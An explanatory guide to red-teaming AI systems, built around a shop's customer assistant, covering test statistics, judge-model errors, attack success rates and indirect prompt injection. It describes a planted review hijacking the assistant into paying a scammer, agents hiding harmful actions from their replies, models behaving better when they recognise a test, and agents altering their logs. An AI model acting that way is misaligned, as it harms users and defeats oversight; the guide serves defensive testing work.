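- Medium findings are notable concerns for which the company should plan a repair.
- Low findings are minor issues to track.

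These definitions leave a lot to judgement, and OWASP expects each organisation to write its own.

None of these lists alone would be enough for the shop. For the planted review, it would want Microsoft's five categories, the full exchange, the severity with reasons, and a proposed repair. It would also need the versions tested and the number of attempts and failures.

### Outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues want outsiders to bring specialist knowledge and independence, discover new risks, and test safeguards under pressure. The choice of people depends on the product. OpenAI prioritised fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

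Outsiders also found problems that OpenAI hadn't asked about. People testing GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and tests that detect any departure from the approved voice. For DALL-E 3, it took testers' prompts, had GPT-4 generate many similar ones, and turned the result into an automated test that it could easily repeat.

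Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the method is expensive, so smaller companies may not be able to afford it. They also warn that testers may learn how to misuse a model before a defence exists, and that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge their answers.

Independence also has limits when a developer chooses the testers, the version they see and the instructions they receive. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI later described a more formal arrangement under which third parties check or add to the evidence for its safety claims. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. It received the final model, a second version that it calls "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary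 users don't see. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication, as METR disclosed at the top.

Arrangements later in 2026 gave assessors more freedom to publish. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

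An embedded assessor can examine internal evidence that no one could get by prompting a model, so these arrangements seem better than testing from outside, but they still depend on the developer's invitation. MITRE's proposal to require independent testing before federal purchases would give outside testers more leverage, because the government can refuse to buy, but not necessarily the same access. A strong programme would need both access and leverage. A kettle shop can get neither, but it can at least hire testers who did not build its assistant, and it can promise not to edit their conclusions.

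### What companies have to do

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers may use internal testers, external testers or both. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

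This duty applies to the model and the company that provides it. The kettle shop doesn't take on the duty by renting the model, even though the refund tool, the search and the customers' data are part of the shop's system. In this respect the law emphasises models, as does the red-teaming practice that Majumdar and colleagues criticise.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum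 standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The effect on red teaming will depend on what those standards require, because an auditor can review a company's controls without attacking a model.

Smaller companies are more likely to face a red teaming requirement in a contract. OWASP's 2025 guide cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims over the output of its AI services. To qualify, start-ups have to red team their products for security problems, copyright issues, abusive content and other harms. A shop that rented its model on such terms would have to test the assistant or risk losing that protection, whatever local law required.

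## What is tested at the unit layer?

At the unit layer, the kettle shop's testers examine the rented model, the filters, the system prompt and the search of the shop's files one at a time.

Testers send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. They also send harmless requests and count how often it refuses. They test the filter on messages that people have labelled, and count the abusive messages it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. They test the search with questions whose correct passages they know, and check that it returns the current warranty and no file that customers shouldn't see. A system prompt does nothing without a model, so testers keep the model fixed and compare two versions of the prompt on the same questions.

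The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if only harmful replies counted. The index combines four public tests with one the company wrote to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

### How a test runs

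Suppose the shop wants to know how often the model gives dangerous electrical advice. Its testers write 200 questions about faulty appliances and record the model version, the system prompt and the setting that controls how random the answers are. They ask each question five times because the answers vary. A scoring rule defines a failure, such as telling a customer to open an appliance that is plugged in. The team also sets a threshold, perhaps two failures per thousand answers, before anyone sees the results, because people may be tempted to relax a limit that the product has just missed. The testers run the same set again after every change to the model, prompt or filter.

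*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model by the same criteria. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may not suit another. The guide does not cover red teaming, but this advice applies equally well to a shop choosing between two models. The guide builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes that draft as preliminary.

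### What the tools automate

Running 200 questions five times by hand after every change would be slow. Two free tools, garak and PyRIT, automate much of this work.

In garak, "probes" send prompts to the system and "detectors" analyse the replies. A harness selects which probes to run and passes the replies to the right detectors, according to *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe, most containing one to five probes. Some detectors look for keywords and others are trained models. The tool saves every reply to a file, so people can check the detectors' results later.

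PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, supplies sets of prompts, converters that change their form, and attack strategies that run over one or several messages. Its scorers can be fixed rules, classifiers or language models, and can return a yes or no, a category or a number on a scale (*PyRIT*, 2024). Microsoft now also offers ready-made scenarios that cover hundreds of test objectives, and a separate screen for manual testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit the toolkit with moving their team from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support.

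*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a common three-model design for automated red teaming. An attack model writes the inputs, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer is a failure. The review recommends an advanced model as the judge, because judging requires a good grasp of context and intent.

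People still have to decide what to test and what counts as harm. A general tool has no questions about kettles, and the review warns that a success rate can mislead when the prompts don't suit the product. People also have to check the results. Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a consultancy's assessment of the version released in July 2026, lists false alarms and the expertise needed to choose objectives and scorers among the toolkit's disadvantages. Thigpen (2025), at Microsoft, says the most effective approach is to have automated tools flag possible risks and experts then analyse them.

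### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let *p* be the chance that one try produces a failure, so the chance that it produces no failure is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect or predict another, the chance that *k* tries produce no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

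Testers can also reverse this reasoning when they see no failures in *n* tries. They solve (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 to find the failure rate *p* at which a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is an upper bound with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

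| True failure rate | At least one failure in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | Clean tries needed to rule the rate out (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that resists all 520 has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a shop whose assistant answers 10,000 similar questions a month could still see 57 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would resist all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

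How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, launching an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the team initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test then has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, the team needs 915 tries without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs 9,204.

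Showing that a change has helped can take even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version. A team that reruns its 200 questions after editing the system prompt will notice a large rise in failures, but it can't tell whether a small failure rate has halved.

### When the tries aren't independent

All these figures assume independence, which test sets often violate. Writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family agree. With 500 prompts in families of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the set carries about as much information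 as 147 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean run then rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

The problem is more extreme when a skilled tester adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first tester learned.

Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. Suppose 100 questions have an average failure rate of 1%. If every question has a 1% chance of failing, asking each one 100 times will produce at least one failure on about 63 of them. If one question always fails and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but more tries won't find another failing question. The shop would respond differently to these two cases, since it could fix the single failing question by changing one passage of the system prompt. Testers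 should therefore keep the results for each question as well as the total.

Kaur gives an example of what gets lost otherwise. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) had produced a reply from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful replies, which matters more to users than the share of prompts that produced them, is therefore unknown.

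### Scoring the answers

The failure rate also depends on how replies are judged. People can follow a subtle policy, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Keyword rules are fast and consistent, but may flag a refusal because it repeats a dangerous word. Many teams now use a language model as the judge, which is practical for thousands of replies but also makes errors.

Microsoft (2026) found that its automatic scorers could miss harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words. Its staff and outside experts then graded hundreds of prompts and replies by hand to measure how well the scorers performed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

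A judge can miss real failures or wrongly flag acceptable answers, and both errors affect the measured failure rate. Let *α* be the true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. The measured rate will on average be *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). When failures are rare, the second term dominates. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and roughly ten in eleven flagged answers will be harmless.

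*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. AVISE is an open-source testing framework from the University of Oulu in Finland. The researchers used it to run 25 test cases against nine open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Each case was a jailbreak spread over several messages. They ran all the cases twice, once with a second model adapting the later messages to the target's replies and once with fixed wording. A small language model judged the final answers, and the researchers then checked all 450 results themselves.

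| | Adapted wording | Fixed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 225 | 225 |
| Failures according to the judge | 113 (50%) | 60 (27%) |
| Failures according to the researchers | 108 (48%) | 19 (8%) |
| False alarms | 12 | 44 |
| Missed failures | 7 | 3 |
| Judge's accuracy | 92% | 79% |

The judge's errors nearly cancelled out on attacks with adapted wording, but on attacks with fixed wording it measured a failure rate more than three times the true one. As a result, adapting the messages looked about twice as effective as leaving them fixed, when by the researchers' own grades it was nearly six times as effective. Lempinen and colleagues explain that the fixed conversations tended to drift off course, which produced answers that their instructions to the judge didn't cover. A team that had checked the judge only on adapted attacks would have overestimated its accuracy on fixed ones.

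Small samples also make the models difficult to compare. In the adapted test, the judge recorded two failures in 25 for Qwen 3.5 and three in 25 for Nemotron 3 Super. The reported 95% confidence intervals, 2–25% and 4–30%, overlap almost completely. They may also be too narrow, because the 25 cases cover only six kinds of crime and so are not fully independent. After the researchers corrected the judge's mistakes, the order reversed, with three failures for Qwen and two for Nemotron.

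Judges can also be manipulated. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which changing the style of replies raised a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate manipulation could make a judge pass every harmful answer. They recommend using several different judges, publishing the judges' instructions and having people grade a sample. For the kettle shop, the sample should include answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that graders can find the harmful answers it missed.

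Bias and other contested social harms raise further scoring problems, which belong to the responsible-AI layer.

### Comparing attack success rates

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the failure they were testing for. This rate can be ambiguous because an "attempt" can mean one reply or a whole series of tries at the same goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that credited a new jailbreak method with a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. The study allowed the older method one reply per harmful request and the new method 392, and counted the new method as successful if the reply that a scoring model picked as the most promising was harmful. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries,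 so the 89% and 31% rates measure different things.

The researchers also took 160 harmful requests from another study and sent them without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, sampling 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the other study. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated method may come from trying many times.

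Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be comparable, so the result of one try can't be compared with the best of 392. The measurements must also be valid, so the prompts have to be harmful and the judge has to be about equally accurate on each system. The second condition often fails. The researchers examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in one test set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

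Using the same judge for both systems is not enough either. In an example from the paper, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%, a false difference of 14 points.

Stating the unit makes a break rate easier to interpret. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% on attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. Under the formula for repeated tries, that would be 69% over 20 attempts, but only if every attack had the same chance of working, which we can't tell from an average.

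### Scale's study of cyber misuse

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a large recent test of single models. All three authors work for Scale, which red teams AI systems for leading AI developers, businesses and public bodies. In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each was a single message with no follow-up. A language model recorded a violation when a reply helped someone attack a system and was specific enough to act on.

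The worst result was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. With this many prompts, chance can't explain the gap between 44% and 16%, even allowing for similarities between prompts. The judge probably raised few false alarms on the best two models, since any false alarms would count toward their rates of under 1%. It may have been less accurate on the open-weight model, whose answers included more borderline cases. It may also have missed real violations by any of the six models.

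Scale has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells such tests and its customers include the kind of company whose models did best. Six models are also too few to support the post's general claim that open-weight models answer much of what others refuse. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but an independent group would need to repeat the test, using a judge whose errors it had measured, before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

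The scoring method is useful even to a reader who doubts the figures. Oathout and colleagues give one score to the user's request and another to how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. The two scores together determine severity. A reply containing a working scanner for software weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The kettle shop could score wiring advice the same way, distinguishing a customer who asks how a kettle works from one who is about to open it.

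Because the study uses a set of single messages, it also leaves out two kinds of testing that Scale recommends. The company advises testing models as coding agents that write and run programs. It also advises scoring conversations as a whole, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

### What a pass leaves open

A clean result applies only to questions like those in the test set. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. But it does mean that a team can't assume its own customers will experience the benchmark's failure rate. Language also matters because, as Srivastava and colleagues note,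 developers tune safeguards mainly on English. A pass in English is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will work for customers who write in Japanese.

Fixed tests also tend to overstate how well a defence works. Developers can gradually tune a model to a known set of questions, and real attackers change their approach when one fails. The review cites work in which attackers adapted to each defence in a recent group and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rates on fixed tests were near zero. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. The shop could also keep some of its own questions private and use them only before a launch.

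A test may find nothing because the test itself is weak. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. If the procedure flags 90% of models with the weakness and only 10% of sound ones, a single clean run multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. If it flags 85% of sound models, a clean run multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. The calculation doesn't hold if a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would with customers.

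Adding more prompts is impractical for very rare harms, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent tries without a failure. Kaur argues that developers should then say openly that the test can't settle the question and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Unit tests can all pass and still miss failures that need tools or retrieved text. The shop's model might refuse every direct request for an improper refund, its filter might catch every abusive message, and its search might always find the right page. Those tests would not show what the model does when that page contains a stranger's instructions and the refund tool is switched on.

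## What appears only at the integration layer?

Suppose a scammer posts a kettle review containing instructions to refund the customer's last order to the scammer's account. Days later, a customer asks the shop's assistant whether the kettle is easy to clean. The search returns the review because it mentions cleaning, the model follows the instructions, and the refund tool pays the scammer.

Each part behaved as its unit tests required. The filter had no abuse to block, the customer demanded nothing the model should refuse, and the refund tool received a correctly formatted request for a real order.

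The failure starts with the model, which reads the shop's instructions and the review as one text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data.

That confusion costs the shop money because the assistant is allowed to issue refunds. The scammer isn't, but the assistant can issue one for anyone whose text it follows. Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". The shop's developers meant the assistant to refund customers with faulty kettles, and may never have considered that reviewers could use it to get refunds too.

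The victim doesn't have to do anything unusual. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may even work without direct input from the user. If the assistant summarised new reviews every night, the planted text could take effect while no customer was online.

### Four trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where information or a request enters a part of the system with more authority, so the system should check it there. The planted review crosses three boundaries before the money leaves, and the assistant's reply crosses a fourth.

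| Boundary | What goes wrong | Control that could stop it | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form to the shop's files | A stranger's text becomes material for the assistant | Keep reviews out of the assistant's search, or screen them | Whether a test review posted through the real form turns up in the search |
| Search results to the model | The model treats the review as an instruction | Label reviews as untrusted, and scan them for instructions | How often the model follows planted text |
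| Model to refund tool | The tool pays the scammer with the shop's authority | Pay only to the card used for the order, or ask a clerk to approve | Whether the tool refuses improper requests sent to it directly |
| Assistant to customer | The reply doesn't mention the refund | Have the payment system send its own receipt | Whether the customer would find out |

By testing each boundary separately, the team can tell which control worked. OWASP advises testers to add a document by the normal route and confirm that the search returns it before they test whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, the system may pass only because the search returned a different document.

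Some controls at the second boundary help much more than others. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) compared defences for five models on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58% of attacks succeeded. Two classifiers designed to screen chat messages reduced this only to about 44%, so a filter that passes its unit tests on abusive messages may offer little protection against instructions hidden in a file. Explicit warnings against following such instructions worked much better, but 14% of attacks still succeeded. Some models also completed fewer of their users' tasks when given the warnings. Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points.

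The third boundary offers the firmest control because ordinary code can compare a refund's destination with the original card, regardless of the model's output. OWASP warns that limits written only in the system prompt are not enforced against injection, so it recommends testing the tool's checks without the model. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) among the measures organisations have begun to apply to agents.

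To prevent harm through the reply itself, such as a planted link, the shop has to rely on keeping strangers' text out of the search and on the weaker controls around the model.

### Tools, memory and other agents

Every tool that returns text gives attackers another way to reach the model. If the assistant can check a parcel's progress, whoever controls the courier's tracking page can add text that the model will read. OWASP recommends listing every agent, tool, data source and input before testing, then trying injection through each external input.

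Tools can also fail without an attacker. OWASP's list includes tool errors, half-finished tasks and conversations that fill the model's context window. For example, if the payment service is slow to confirm a refund, the assistant might try again and pay twice. A unit test of the model or the payment service alone would not reveal this.

If the planted review leads the assistant to save a false note about the refund policy in its memory, the note could affect customers' later conversations even after the shop has deleted the review. To find this failure, testers need at least two conversations and should read the stored notes between them. They should also check that deleting a document removes it from the search index and any temporary copies. OWASP cautions that even within a single conversation, a model that resists one message may comply after a long series of them.

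When several agents work together, each handover is a trust boundary. Suppose the assistant passes difficult complaints to a second agent with a higher refund limit. The second agent may accept a request because it came from inside the company, even though a stranger wrote it. OWASP's cases include an agent that misleads the one coordinating it, and an agent that gains extra permissions through a chain of delegation. The shop's testers could plant text in the handover message and see whether the second agent checks the order itself.

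The clerk who approves large refunds needs testing too, and OWASP suggests checking whether urgency, confusion or tiredness gets a bad request through.

OWASP gives no success rates for its memory and multi-agent tests, and the large public evaluations of indirect injection mostly test single agents. A team that adds a second agent can therefore find good advice on what to test, but little evidence of how often multi-agent systems fail.

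### What public evaluations have found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. Its tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

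The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. Testing only with known attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

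CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The average was still well below 100% after 25 tries, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason, and because sending a harmless email to a stranger matters far less than running a malicious program.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour.

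Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category that would include an improper refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so the comparison was not controlled, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that testing only what customers type would miss much of the risk. When the organisers later replayed a selection of the attacks, most agents failed on nearly all the behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

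The largest comparable study of 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, covers only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack succeeded if it caused a harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, also kept the agent's final reply from revealing it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

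These rates are lower than those of 2025, but they don't measure progress, because the later competition added the concealment requirement and counted individual attempts. The earlier one counted user sessions, which could contain many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. A scammer writing a kettle review would know much less, but could post many reviews and wait for one to work. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among those tested, co-wrote the paper, although software checked the agents' actions in most scenarios.

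More capable models aren't reliably safer. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and it could have been due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since added a public bounty for attacks on the agent software that companies use.

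Recorded attacks from these competitions now rarely work on the best models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a published account of the model's tests) gives results for 1,804 of them. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with 15 tries. With 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

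The same document shows that a model can resist nearly all recorded attacks and still fail often against a trained attacker. On the recorded attacks, Fable 5.1's failure rate in coding after 15 tries was 0.3%. In a separate test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 tries at Fable 5.1 in each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when extra detectors checked incoming text. Anthropic describes this harder test as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real one would not have practised on the same scenarios and might be noticed after many failures.

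Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly report, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, that human red teamers may be running out of attacks that work on Google's recent Gemini models. They built an automated attacker that adapts to its failures and allowed it up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one.

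The attacker's goal in these scenarios was an unrelated tool call that was usually harmless in itself. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. So the 34 failures don't mean that Argon would have carried out 34 harmful actions. The researchers also switched off the protections Google puts around its models. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, and a shop wouldn't want reviewers to control its assistant for any purpose.

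### Scoring what was done

An assistant's reply is poor evidence of what it did. After paying the scammer, it can still give a polite, correct answer to the question about cleaning. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs but also did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of them. It often treated the planted instructions as a normal part of the job.

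Integration tests therefore look for changes in the environment. Nguyen and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated copy of a computer, then checked the copy for effects such as altered passwords or stolen files before deleting it. The kettle shop could compare its refund ledger, order records, outgoing email and the assistant's saved notes before and after each test. It should also run the same conversation without the planted review, because the assistant may sometimes pay wrong refunds anyway.

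Checks of the environment can miss harm that leaves unexpected traces, so Nguyen and colleagues also had a language model read the record of each run and judge whether the attack had succeeded. On average, the success rate was 19.6% according to the judge model and 15.4% according to the environment checks. For GPT-5.4, the judge model's rate was lower than that of the checks, at 12.6% compared with 19.6%. A comparison with human graders suggested that the judge model tended to miss successful attacks. A person should review any run on which the two methods disagree.

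The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Dziemian and colleagues used code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to check whether its reply gave the attack away. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its reply did not reveal the attack, so the published success rate is 8.5%. For the shop, the 16% would be at least as important, since a stolen refund is a loss even if the assistant mentions it.

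Testers should record blocked attempts too. If the model requests a refund to the scammer and the tool blocks it, the shop loses nothing, but the model has still failed and only one control prevented the loss.

### Choosing among too many combinations

Suppose outside text can reach the assistant in six places and the assistant has eight tools. Testing each of the 48 pairs with ten wordings, and repeating each wording five times, takes 2,400 runs for a single model and system prompt, not counting tests of long conversations or memory. Nguyen and colleagues had 40 tasks and 56 attacks, or up to 2,240 combinations per model. They ran only the combinations in which the attack suited the task, and ran each once.

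Attacks that succeed in one piece of agent software may fail in another. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own agent software and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. The change of software may not explain the whole drop, because the attacks were chosen for having worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software. The type of task also makes a large difference. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on that model never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th try without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

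Even careful testers can be wrong about which configuration they tested. Anthropic disclosed that some results in its earlier system cards were labelled as being without extended reasoning when the models were in fact using it, because a default setting had changed. In the newer tests on recorded attacks, a safety classifier sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, so those results describe a product with two models. OWASP advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product.

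Whether a test finds a weakness also depends on the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker did not succeed within 150 queries in any of the 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13. A team that tests with an older model may therefore pass an assistant that a newer model can break.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls the space of possible attacks enormous, so teams have to choose which attacks to try. OWASP ranks failures in agents by how much the agent can do unsupervised and whether the effects persist, can spread to other agents and can be reversed. On this scale, a refund to a stranger's account ranks above a rude reply, and a false note in a memory shared by all customers may rank above both. OWASP also recommends confirming that each control works in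 normal use before attacking it, since an elaborate attack on a refund limit that has never worked would waste time.

Testers can draw on attacks from the competitions. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A small set of attacks that work on strong models is therefore likely to reveal more than a large set that works only on weak ones. The researchers keep most of the attack texts private but offer to run the full set on request.

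Known attacks are useful for quick checks after each change to the assistant, but CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to pay for new ones before a launch. The shop's specialists could develop attacks on some customer requests and test them on others, as CAISI did, to learn whether they had found a general weakness or a flaw in one conversation. If the budget is limited, the shop should start with the paths that connect a stranger's text to a payment or a customer's personal data.

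## What does the security layer add?

The security layer tests parts of the kettle shop's system that an attacker can target without going through the model, such as the server that runs the assistant, the password to the order database or an engineer's laptop. Unit and integration tests reach the assistant mainly through text that its model will read.

The assistant connects to the website, the model provider and the payment service through interfaces called APIs. Each connection needs a credential, such as a secret key. Testers check whether every API requires a valid credential, whether strangers can find any of the keys, and what a stolen key would give access to. OWASP also tells them to check that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. Otherwise the shop might investigate an improper refund using records the attacker had edited.

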